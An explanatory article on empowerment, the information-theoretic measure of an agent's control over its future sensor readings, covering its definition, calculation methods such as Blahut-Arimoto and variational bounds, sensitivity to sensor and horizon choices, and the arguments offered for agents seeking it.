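# "All else being equal, be empowered": empowerment as an objective for agents that learn on their own

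## What does "all else being equal, be empowered" mean?

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what it senses next, such as a robot, an animal or a character in a simulated world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and proposed that an agent with nothing more specific to do should move towards situations where it has more empowerment. The proposal belongs to research on intrinsic motivation, meaning drives that an agent computes from its own experience or abilities, without a reward set for a task. A well-fed animal that goes exploring is an example. The mathematics comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to describe communication channels.

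### The problem with utility functions

A designer who builds an adaptive system usually gives it a utility function, a rule that scores each situation so that the system can prefer those with higher scores. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent receives a score at each step as a reward. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Klyubin and colleagues objected to the work this takes. Someone has to express every new task, and every change in the system's body, in terms of the function, and a function tuned for one robot and one job rarely suits another.

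Klyubin and colleagues looked to biology for something more general and found homeostasis. An organism keeps certain "essential variables", such as body temperature, sugar level and acidity, within bounds, and can tell from any drift which way to act. This mechanism is simple and universal, but the variables evolved separately in different groups of organisms, so a designer who borrows homeostasis still has to decide what the robot should keep steady. They wanted a function that needed no such list. An agent should be able to compute it from local knowledge, without a long history or a map of the whole world, and the same function should apply to any body in any environment.

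One of their models was the board game Othello, where players generally do better when they have more moves available. Strategists call this mobility, and their advice to seek it already carries the qualification "everything else being equal". But counting moves does not carry over directly to animals and robots. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, explains why: several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory can take account of both facts.

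### From the bit to channel capacity

A bit is a unit of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty because its two outcomes are equally likely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a variable with ten equally likely values, which has about 3.32 bits. The average uncertainty of a variable $Y$ is called its entropy, written $H(Y)$.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells, on average, about another:

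$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about $Y$ before $X$ is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a coin, and the lamp always turns on or off to match. Knowing the switch's position then gives one bit of information about the lamp, or zero bits if the bulb is dead.

Now suppose that the same person leaves a working switch up all year. The lamp is always on, no uncertainty remains for the switch to remove, and the mutual information is zero, although nothing is wrong with the wiring. Channel capacity describes the wiring itself. It is the largest mutual information that any way of using the input could achieve:

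$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, or how often the person puts the switch in each position. Putting it up half the time and down half the time gives the maximum, one bit, so the capacity is one bit however the person actually uses the switch. If unreliable wiring puts the lamp in the wrong state at random one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits.

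Capacity in this sense also measures causal influence, whereas mutual information measures only statistical association. Someone who carries an umbrella on grey mornings creates a statistical link between umbrellas and rain, even though the umbrella has no effect on the weather. If umbrellas were handed out by lottery, the link would disappear. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) formalize the same requirement in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the field. To measure an agent's influence, one has to set its actions from outside and observe what follows, because its ordinary actions respond to conditions that also affect the outcome.

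### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent and its world as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At time $t$ the agent reads its sensor $S_t$ and performs an action $A_t$. The action changes the rest of the system, $R_t$, which includes the environment, and the changed system produces the next sensor reading. For example, a person in a dark room completes the loop once by pressing a light switch and seeing a desk, then starts it again by walking towards the desk.

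To measure empowerment, they cut the link from sensor to action and imagine an agent with "free will", one that can perform any sequence of $n$ actions. They treat the sequence as a message sent and the sensor reading $n$ steps later as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel between the two:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} \sum_{a_t^n,\,s_{t+n}} p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)\, p(a_t^n)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)}{p(s_{t+n})}$$

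The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathfrak{E}$ is empowerment, in bits.
- $n$ is the horizon, the number of time steps over which the agent's influence counts.
- $A_t^n$ is the sequence of actions $(A_t, A_{t+1}, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$, and $a_t^n$ is one particular sequence, such as "left, left, forward".
- $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action, and $s_{t+n}$ is one particular reading.
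- $p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t^n)$ is the probability of that reading after that sequence. These probabilities make up the channel. The agent's body and its world fix them.
- $p(a_t^n)$ is the probability with which the imagined agent picks each sequence. The maximum runs over every possible distribution of this kind.
- $p(s_{t+n})$ is the probability of the reading averaged over all the sequences, each weighted by $p(a_t^n)$.

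The fraction compares how likely a reading is after one sequence with how likely it is in general. It equals 1, and its logarithm is 0, when choosing that sequence doesn't change how likely the reading is.

Two cases from the 2005 paper illustrate the formula. In the first, an agent has a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result. Every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the agent has zero bits of empowerment. In the second, an agent can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart. The best distribution gives each result a probability of ½, so each fraction is 1 divided by ½, or 2, and its logarithm is one bit. The agent would have one bit whether it had two actions or a hundred, because actions with the same effect count as one. When every action has a single certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings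 the agent can reach.

The formula as it stands does not mention where the agent starts, and an agent that is to choose between places needs a value for each of them. Salge and colleagues therefore also define empowerment for a given state $r$ of the world:

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A \mid r)$$

Here $A$ and $S$ stand for the action sequence and the later reading. The difference can be large. For example, two equally likely rooms might have light switches with opposite wiring. Averaged over both rooms, "up" and "down" each turn the light on half the time, so the capacity is zero. Calculated for each room separately, it is one bit. Researchers say an agent seeks empowerment when it acts to reach states where $\mathfrak{E}(r)$ is high.

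### What the agent could do

An agent's habits have no effect on its empowerment, because the formula takes a maximum over all distributions of actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that someone has removed the agent's controller and left only the "empty shell" of its body. Belikov points out that empowerment therefore depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of available actions, and not on the policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Strictly speaking, then, an agent cannot maximise the empowerment of its current state, which is already a maximum, and can only move to a state with higher empowerment.

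*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses two hikers to illustrate the difference between having control and exerting it. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with every trail down still open, is in control. A hiker who walks down one of the trails is actively exerting control. The paper uses "potential empowerment" for the 2005 measure, channel capacity, and "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. On the same mountain, an agent that seeks potential empowerment goes up, while agents trained for effective empowerment spread out downhill.

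Writers do not always distinguish channel capacity from effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms. Only one agent has a key, and the paper says that this agent has more empowerment even if it chooses to stay where it is. That is true of channel capacity, but a key adds no effective empowerment if the agent's behaviour leaves no chance that it will use the key.

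For the same reason, as Salge and colleagues explicitly state, an empowerment-driven agent uses the distribution of actions that attains the maximum to work out how it could affect the world, but follows a different distribution when it acts. A robot at a crossroads with four open exits calculates its empowerment there as two bits by imagining that it takes each exit a quarter of the time, but it may then stay where it is.

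### What the agent can perceive

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor, so an effect that the agent cannot sense adds nothing to its empowerment. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the patient has no control over the neuron in this sense. They also compare turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right, which count as the same action if the sensor registers only which page is open. If it also registers the movement of the hands, the actions count as different and the reader has more empowerment.

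Someone has to decide what an artificial agent's sensor registers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its formula as a matrix $C$, which selects the components of the world's full state that the agent seeks to control. The choice can change behaviour completely. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ant in a closed arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, away from the walls. When they measured it over only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball.

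In Crafter, a survival game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies, the same researchers measured empowerment over the character's inventory but left out health, hunger and thirst. Full control over health includes the ability to lower it, and they did not want the agent to learn such skills.

A designer who uses empowerment does not have to say which temperature or ball position is good, which makes the job easier than writing a utility function. But the designer still has to choose which variables count, and this brings back part of the difficulty that Klyubin and colleagues had found in homeostasis. The designer also has to choose the horizon, which Klyubin and colleagues call the main free variable of the model in their 2008 paper. They give the example of a predator. Chasing prey lowers its empowerment in the short term but restores it in the long term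 if the hunt succeeds.

An agent that calculates its own empowerment also relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could in principle have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A prisoner who wrongly thinks the cell door is locked has less subjective empowerment than objective empowerment.

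### Three strengths of the principle

The literature differs on how much weight an agent should give to empowerment when it also has another goal. In the weakest version, empowerment is a default. In a stronger version, it is a term added to a task reward, and in the strongest, it is the sole objective.

Under the default reading, empowerment guides an agent only where it has no other preference. The 2005 paper presents the idea as a rule of thumb for somebody who does not know what to do. In 2008 the same researchers were looking for a principle that would operate "in absence of overwhelming imprinted drives", with more specific tasks added on top. Salge and colleagues attach a similar condition, "in absence of specific goals", to their hypothesis that evolved organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment. Let $V(x)$ be the value of state $x$ for the agent's task. The agent prefers $x$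 to $y$ if $V(x) > V(y)$. If the two values are equal, it prefers the state with the higher empowerment $\mathfrak{E}$. An Othello player who sees two equally promising moves and takes the one that keeps more moves open is following this rule. For an agent without a task, all states have equal task value, so it chooses between them by empowerment alone.

In the middle version, empowerment affects the choice even when the options differ in task value. In its simplest form, the agent maximises $V(x) + \beta\,\mathfrak{E}(x)$, where the designer sets $\beta$, the amount of task value that one bit of empowerment is worth. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, developed a method of this general kind for reinforcement learning. They expected empowerment to steer agents towards good behaviour early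 in training. On simulated robots, they reported better initial performance than leading methods and competitive final performance.

Adding empowerment to task value with a weight $\beta$ does more than the default rule, which uses empowerment only to break ties. For example, one state might have a task value of 10 and three bits of empowerment, and another a task value of 9 and five bits. The default rule picks the first. The weighted sum picks the second when $\beta = 1$, by 14 to 13, but the first when $\beta = 0.4$, by 11.2 to 11. The weighted sum is consistent with "all else being equal", since it favours the more empowered of two states with equal task value. But the phrase doesn't specify how much task value to give up for empowerment, so it cannot justify any particular $\beta$. The 2008 paper leaves some room for such a mixture by suggesting that its principle might also "modulate"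 existing drives.

In the strong version, empowerment is the agent's only objective. The best-known early demonstration is a pole-balancing experiment from 2008. A pole was hinged to the top of a wheeled cart, and the controller could only push the cart one way or the other with a force of 10 newtons. At every step it chose the push that led to the state with the higher expected empowerment over the next ten steps. It kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. Ji, Lin and colleagues have since trained agents in the game Crafter without external reward. Their agents gathered materials, made tools and unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method driven by intrinsic exploration.

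These results are evidence that empowerment can produce sensible behaviour on its own, but they don't distinguish empowerment as a default from empowerment as the sole objective. The agent had no other aim in either experiment, and without one the two rules lead to the same behaviour. They differ once the agent is given a task. Klyubin and colleagues consider a user who wants the pole to fall to the right. They answer that upright is still the best position to wait in, since it is easy to let the pole fall from there and impossible to bring it back up afterwards. This is a good defence of empowerment as a default, but an agent with empowerment as its sole objective would keep balancing the pole and never carry out the request. Salge and colleagues accept that an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants unless that state is highly empowered.

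The title's first four words therefore fit the default best. The same authors call empowerment a "universal" utility function because its definition stays the same for every agent and every environment. A function can be universal in this sense and still give way to a task. Their paraphrase of the title keeps the condition: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

It is less clear how equal "everything else" has to be. Exact ties are rare outside board games and toy worlds. A robot that can distinguish task values a thousandth of a point apart will almost never compare states by their empowerment, so a designer who wants the default to have some effect must decide how small a difference in task value to ignore. Choosing this tolerance is as much a matter of judgement as choosing $\beta$, and Klyubin and colleagues propose no value for either.

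## How is an agent's empowerment calculated?

When every action has one certain result, an agent's empowerment can be calculated by counting the different outcomes its actions can produce. Noise and longer horizons make the calculation harder, and eventually the agent has to use an estimate because calculating the exact value is no longer feasible.

### Counting what the agent can reach

In a deterministic world, the action sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading that follows, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(S)$. This is largest when all the readings within reach are equally likely. If there are $m$ of them, then

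$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 m$$

Klyubin and colleagues applied this to an agent on an endless square grid. At each step the agent moves left, right, forward or back, or stays put, and its sensor reports its position. In $n$ steps it can reach every cell that is $n$ or fewer moves away. There is one cell at distance 0, and there are four at distance 1, eight at distance 2 and $4k$ at distance $k$, so the total is

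$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

This gives 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. The agent's five-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. It can choose from $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five actions, but most lead to the same cell as some other sequence.

Because of these duplicates, an agent that picks all sequences equally often does not reach the capacity. With two steps there are 25 sequences and 13 cells. Five of the sequences lead back to the starting cell (staying twice, or stepping out in any of the four directions and returning), while only one leads to the cell two places to the right. Picking all 25 equally often gives 3.54 bits of mutual information, slightly less than the maximum of $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$. To get the maximum, the agent has to end up in every cell equally often. *Variational Information Maximisation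 for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) proves that in a deterministic world the agent can do this by weighting each sequence by one over the number of sequences with the same result. The five sequences that return to the start then have a total probability of 1/13, and the single sequence that leads two places to the right also has probability 1/13.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. In one version the box was fixed, and an agent that tried to enter its cell stayed where it was. In another the agent could push the box ahead of it. They calculated five-step empowerment for both versions, with and without a sensor for the box's position:

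| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's movement. An agent right beside the box cannot enter the box's cell, and going around takes two extra steps, which puts the two farthest cells directly behind the box out of reach. The agent can still reach 58 cells, so its empowerment is 5.86 bits. Perceiving the box makes no difference, since the agent cannot move the box.

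A pushable box raises empowerment in the cells around it if the agent can perceive the box. The agent still reaches the same 61 cells, but two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places, and each combination of agent and box positions counts separately. The highest empowerment, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 combinations. Without a sensor for the box, those combinations look the same to the agent, and the empowerment map is as flat as on the empty grid. The researchers used the same formula in every case and never told the agent that boxes matter.

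They also calculated empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, the values ran from 1 to 2.32 bits, so the agent could reach two to five cells. With a horizon of ten steps, they ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the other cells, so an agent that looks only ten steps ahead can learn something about its position in the whole maze.

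This relation between local and global properties is not guaranteed. Salge and colleagues describe later work by Anthony and others, who found a similar relation in a box-pushing world and in random networks. The relation failed when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, because a five-step calculation contains no information about something six steps away.

### When actions have uncertain results

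Noise makes counting insufficient, because the agent may be able to reach a state without being able to reach it reliably. Suppose an agent has two actions, "left" and "right", and each has the opposite effect 10% of the time. By symmetry, the best distribution uses both equally often. The agent then ends up on each side half the time, so $H(S) = 1$ bit. The uncertainty that remains once the action is known is

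$$H(S \mid A) = -0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits, the same as for the light switch with unreliable wiring. An error rate of one in ten therefore costs the agent almost half of its control.

Symmetry gave the best distribution here, but most channels have none. The standard method for those is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts from a guess at the best distribution and improves it in rounds. For example, imagine a lamp with a faulty button. Pressing the button turns the lamp on half the time, and leaving it alone always keeps the lamp dark. The algorithm works as follows:

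1. Give every action some probability, for example ½ to pressing and ½ to leaving the button alone. No action may start at zero, because the later steps multiply these probabilities and could never raise a zero.
2. Calculate how often each reading occurs overall. The lamp is on ½ × ½ = 25% of the time and dark 75% of the time.
3. Score each action by how much its results differ from this overall pattern:

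$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

Pressing scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.208 bits. Leaving the button alone scores log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

4. Average the scores, weighted by the probabilities of the actions. The result, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information for the current distribution.
5. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Pressing falls to 0.464 and leaving the button alone rises to 0.536.
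6. Return to step 2, and stop when the average barely changes from one round to the next.

| Round | Probability of pressing | Score for pressing | Score for leaving alone | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm moves probability towards the action with the more distinctive results until both actions have the same score, after which no further shift would help. The capacity always lies between the average and the highest score, so three rounds are enough to show that it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

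### How an agent acts on the number

Empowerment assigns a value to each state, and the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. The simplest rule is greedy: the agent looks one action ahead and picks the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment. It needs a model of its surroundings to predict the state $s'$ that each action will lead to. It calculates the empowerment of each predicted state, averages these values where the result is uncertain, and chooses

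$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\, \mathfrak{E}(s')$$

Suppose an agent can move left, move right or stay in a corridor of seven cells with a wall at each end. With a horizon of two steps, the agent can reach three cells from cell 1, four from cell 2 and five from cell 3. The empowerment of these cells is 1.58, 2.00 and 2.32 bits. An agent in cell 2 compares the three values and moves right, away from the wall. In cell 3 it gains nothing by going further, because cells 4 and 5 also have 2.32 bits.

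An agent that sampled its actions from the distribution that attains the capacity would behave differently. From cell 2 it would be equally likely to end up in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, so half the time it would finish where it began or closer to the wall. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) therefore describes the distribution as a way to score a state. Mohamed and Rezende considered using it as a behaviour policy and noted that the resulting behaviour varies widely, since the agent is equally likely to end up in any state it can reach.

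When an action could lead to several states, and the agent will be able to tell which one it has reached, it should calculate the empowerment of each state and then average those values. If an action leads at random to one of the two rooms with opposite light switches, this correctly gives one bit, whereas averaging the rooms before calculating empowerment would give zero.

Mohamed and Rezende tested the greedy rule in a maze that was filling with lava. At every step, the agent took whichever of nine available actions had the highest expected empowerment. It built a wall at the entrance to a corridor, which kept the lava out, although it had no reward for surviving.

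Like any hill-climbing method, the greedy rule can also get stuck at a local maximum. An agent in a maze can stay put, so it may stop at a cell with higher empowerment than its neighbours but lower empowerment than cells farther away. On the grid, an agent ten cells from the pushable box has the same empowerment, 5.93 bits, in every direction, so the rule doesn't guide it towards the box. Mohamed and Rezende suggest, as one remedy, treating empowerment as a reward and planning for its long-run total, so that the agent can accept a lower value now for a higher one later.

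### Plans that respond to what happens

The calculations so far use open-loop sequences, in which the agent chooses all its actions before it starts. People seldom act this way, and in a noisy world these calculations can leave out most of an agent's control.

Suppose an agent walks up to a panel with two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green. A coin toss decides which is which after the agent has set off, and the buttons light up in their colours when it arrives. An open-loop plan has to be "walk, then press left" or "walk, then press right". Both plans produce red half the time and green half the time, so the choice of plan doesn't affect the odds, and the agent's open-loop empowerment over the final colour is 0 bits. A closed-loop agent can follow the policy "walk, then press whichever button is red" or "walk, then press whichever button is green". Each policy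 always produces the chosen colour, so the agent's closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment for the same sensor and horizon. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a policy may ignore what the agent observes, so the policies covered by the closed-loop maximum include fixed action sequences. In a deterministic world, the two values are equal for a final sensor reading, because an agent that knows its starting state learns nothing new on the way. The usual closed-loop definition replaces mutual information with directed information, a change that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits to Capdepuy.

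In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that the choice between open and closed loop would make little difference in most scenarios. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a world in which this choice reverses the agent's preferences. A narrow corridor opens onto a large square with two kinds of cell, arranged like the colors on a chessboard. On one kind, only moves left and right are safe, and on the other, only moves up and down. An unsafe move sends the agent to a corner that it can rarely leave. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that does not observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

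Exact open-loop empowerment, calculated for one to six steps, was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer. An agent that relied on these values would have stayed in the corridor. A closed-loop agent observes its position as it moves, so it can cross the square safely. The number of cells it can reach there grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, so its empowerment, which is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, also rises. An agent that used closed-loop empowerment would move to the middle of the square.

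They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents on ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, with 25 steps, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 states and the closed-loop agent 45.9. On a small open grid, with six steps, the figures were 2.7 and 5.8. These are estimates from trained agents, so part of the gap may come from differences in how well each agent learned. The open-loop values for the chessboard world are exact, so they don't have this problem. Together, the results show that the 2013 expectation fails where noise accumulates, as it does in most physical settings.

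### Why long horizons need an estimate

An agent with $N$ actions and a horizon of $K$ steps has $N^K$ possible sequences. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to score each one. According to Mohamed and Rezende, the computation it needs is proportional to $N^K S^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. If the agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, $S$ can be as large as $2^{400}$.

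The number of closed-loop policies grows even faster, because each policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. With two actions, two possible observations after each step and three steps, there are 8 fixed action sequences but $2^{1+2+4} = 128$ policies.

Salge and colleagues describe impoverished empowerment, in which the agent saves work by keeping only the few sequences that contribute most to its empowerment and extending those. Mohamed and Rezende instead maximize a lower bound on the mutual information, which they took from earlier work by Barber and Agakov.

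The derivation starts by writing mutual information the other way round, as what the final state $s'$ tells about the actions. Here $a$ is a whole sequence, $s$ is the starting state, and $\omega(a \mid s)$ is the distribution from which the imagined agent draws its sequences:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is the entropy of $\omega$. The second is the uncertainty about the sequence that remains once somebody has seen the result:

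$$H(A \mid S', s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(a \mid s', s)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over sequences and their results. To get $p(a \mid s', s)$, the probability that sequence $a$ led to result $s'$, the agent would have to compare all the sequences that could have produced $s'$, which is the enumeration it needs to avoid. Mohamed and Rezende therefore replace $p$ with a decoder $q(a \mid s', s)$, a neural network that looks at the start and the result and guesses what the agent did. The difference this makes is

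$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(a \mid s', s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{q(a \mid s', s)}\right] \geq 0$$

The last expression is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Replacing $p$ with $q$ can therefore only lower the total:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \geq H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\right]$$

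For the agent whose two actions fail 10% of the time, a perfect decoder that sees the result assigns 90% probability to the matching action, and the bound equals the true value, 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits. An underconfident decoder that assigns 70% yields 0.36 bits. An overconfident one that assigns 99% yields 0.32 bits, because the rare failures then reduce the bound sharply.

The agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting, observing the results and averaging, without knowing the probability of any result. Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from past experience to identify which sequence led to which result. Then the agent raises the probability of sequences that the decoder identifies easily. With a perfect decoder and an exact second step, this would be the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The computation required by the networks that represent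 action sequences grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states, using a horizon of five steps. The maps of high and low empowerment matched. In a world with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an $R^2$ of 0.90. A greedy agent needs only the correct order of the states, so estimates this good would lead it to the same places as the exact values. But the exact method works only in small worlds, so the comparison does not show how accurate the estimates are in the large worlds for which the researchers designed them.

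The bound should be used with caution in large worlds for two reasons. The first is that the gap between the bound and the true value may differ from state to state. If one state has 3 bits of empowerment and an estimate of 2.9, while another has 4 bits but an estimate of 2.5 because the decoder has had little training there, the agent will prefer the worse state. Gregor and colleagues had this problem when they applied the same bound to closed-loop policies. Their decoder performed badly in unfamiliar states, and the low scores discouraged the agent from visiting them.

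The second reason is statistical. The inequality holds for true averages, but an agent has only a finite sample, which may by chance give a value that is too high. According to *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), a lower bound that holds with high confidence and without assumptions about the distribution requires an exponential number of samples. In practice, the method replaces an exact value that the agent cannot feasibly compute with an estimate that has no strong guarantee.

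### How the horizon and the sensor change the ranking

Even an exact calculation depends on choices somebody has to make first. For example, one agent might be at the centre of a closed room of three by three cells, and another in the middle of a long east-west corridor. Both can move in four directions or stay put.

| Sensor | Horizon | Closed room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full position | 2 steps | 9 readings, 3.17 bits | 5 readings, 2.32 bits |
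| Full position | 5 steps | 9 readings, 3.17 bits | 11 readings, 3.46 bits |
| East-west position only | 2 steps | 3 readings, 1.58 bits | 5 readings, 2.32 bits |

The room is more empowering over two steps, but the corridor is more empowering over five, because the agent in the room soon runs out of new cells to reach. Changing the sensor can also reverse the order. If the agent perceives only its east-west position, the corridor is more empowering even over two steps.

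Some choices of horizon or sensor make it impossible to rank states by empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 100-cell maze could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment. The same happens if the sensor records every action the agent has taken, because every sequence of actions then counts as a different result wherever the agent starts. An agent that can do and perceive everything has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

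A longer horizon is sometimes harmless. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) found that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, capacity levels off as the control signal gets longer, because only the recent part of the signal still affects the state. How far back that part reaches depends on how quickly the system responds. In such systems, any horizon much longer than that gives nearly the same value.

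A programmer can also change the ranking by accident. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which the program records as 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 and 1.2, which the program records as 1. The agent therefore appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. This difference is an error unless the agent's real sensor is equally coarse.

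Klyubin and colleagues claimed that the definition of empowerment is universal, and the table supports this, since one formula produced every value in it. But these reversals show that there is no universal ranking of states. Whether the room or the corridor is more empowering depends on the choice of sensor and horizon. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the method has "minor niche-dependent parameters", but these choices are not minor, because they can reverse the agent's preference.

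The problem is less serious for animals than for machines. An animal's body determines what it can sense and do, so only the horizon has to be chosen. The designer of an artificial agent chooses both the sensor and the horizon, and can adjust them until the agent does something that looks sensible. In Salge and colleagues' simulation, a pendulum with typical settings swung up and balanced, but with other time steps and limits on the motor's power it swung back and forth or came to rest hanging down. A demonstration that empowerment leads to useful behaviour is therefore more convincing when the researchers fixed the settings in advance, or when the behaviour persists across a wide range of them.

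## Why should an agent without a task keep its options open?

An agent can calculate its empowerment in every state it might move to and still have no reason to prefer a high value. Klyubin and colleagues and Salge and colleagues have between them given four reasons for the preference. Written out as arguments, they look like this:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Every agent has a channel from its actions to its sensors. Every such channel has a capacity in bits. | One measure can guide any agent in any environment. |
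| Evolution | Survival gives feedback rarely and late. Empowerment gives feedback at once, and states with more of it tend to be better for survival. | Evolution makes smoother progress with a drive towards empowerment. |
| Preparedness | An agent without a task may get one later. An agent with more options can carry out more of the possible tasks. | Until a task arrives, the agent should keep its options open. |
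| Survival | A dead agent has zero empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment avoids states where it has little. | A drive towards empowerment protects the agent's life. |

### One measure for every agent

The premises of the universality argument are true of anything that senses and acts, but they don't show that more empowerment is better. The negative of empowerment can also be calculated for every agent in every environment, and an agent that maximised it would try to paralyse itself. Universality makes a measure convenient, but we need a separate reason to want more of what it measures.

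For evidence, Klyubin and colleagues look at existing measures of success in particular settings: the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. They argue that a higher value means more options in each case. Sugar gives the bacterium more time to move to promising places, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. These examples make it plausible that options are usually useful, but the researchers picked cases that fit, and three such cases can't establish a rule for all agents.

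### Quick feedback for evolution

Natural selection favours a behaviour only through its effect on survival and reproduction. That effect may take a long time to appear, and a single wrong action can be fatal. A population can also try only a small fraction of all possible behaviours. An organism would therefore benefit from a signal that it can calculate from the next few moments and that still guides it towards survival. Salge and colleagues compare such a signal to pain. An animal that touches a fire moves away because it feels pain, without having to work out how burns affect its life expectancy.

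In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment in this role in three scenarios, including pole balancing. With the pole and cart at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. It drops abruptly to zero beyond a critical angle, where no series of ten pushes can change how the pole ends up. A pole that leans to one side but is already swinging back up can give the agent about 0.07 bits more than an upright pole at rest. The agent cannot reach those states with its own pushes and stay in them, so it balances the pole instead. It keeps the pole up indefinitely without an overall plan or looking more than eleven steps ahead, which is what the evolutionary argument requires of a local signal.

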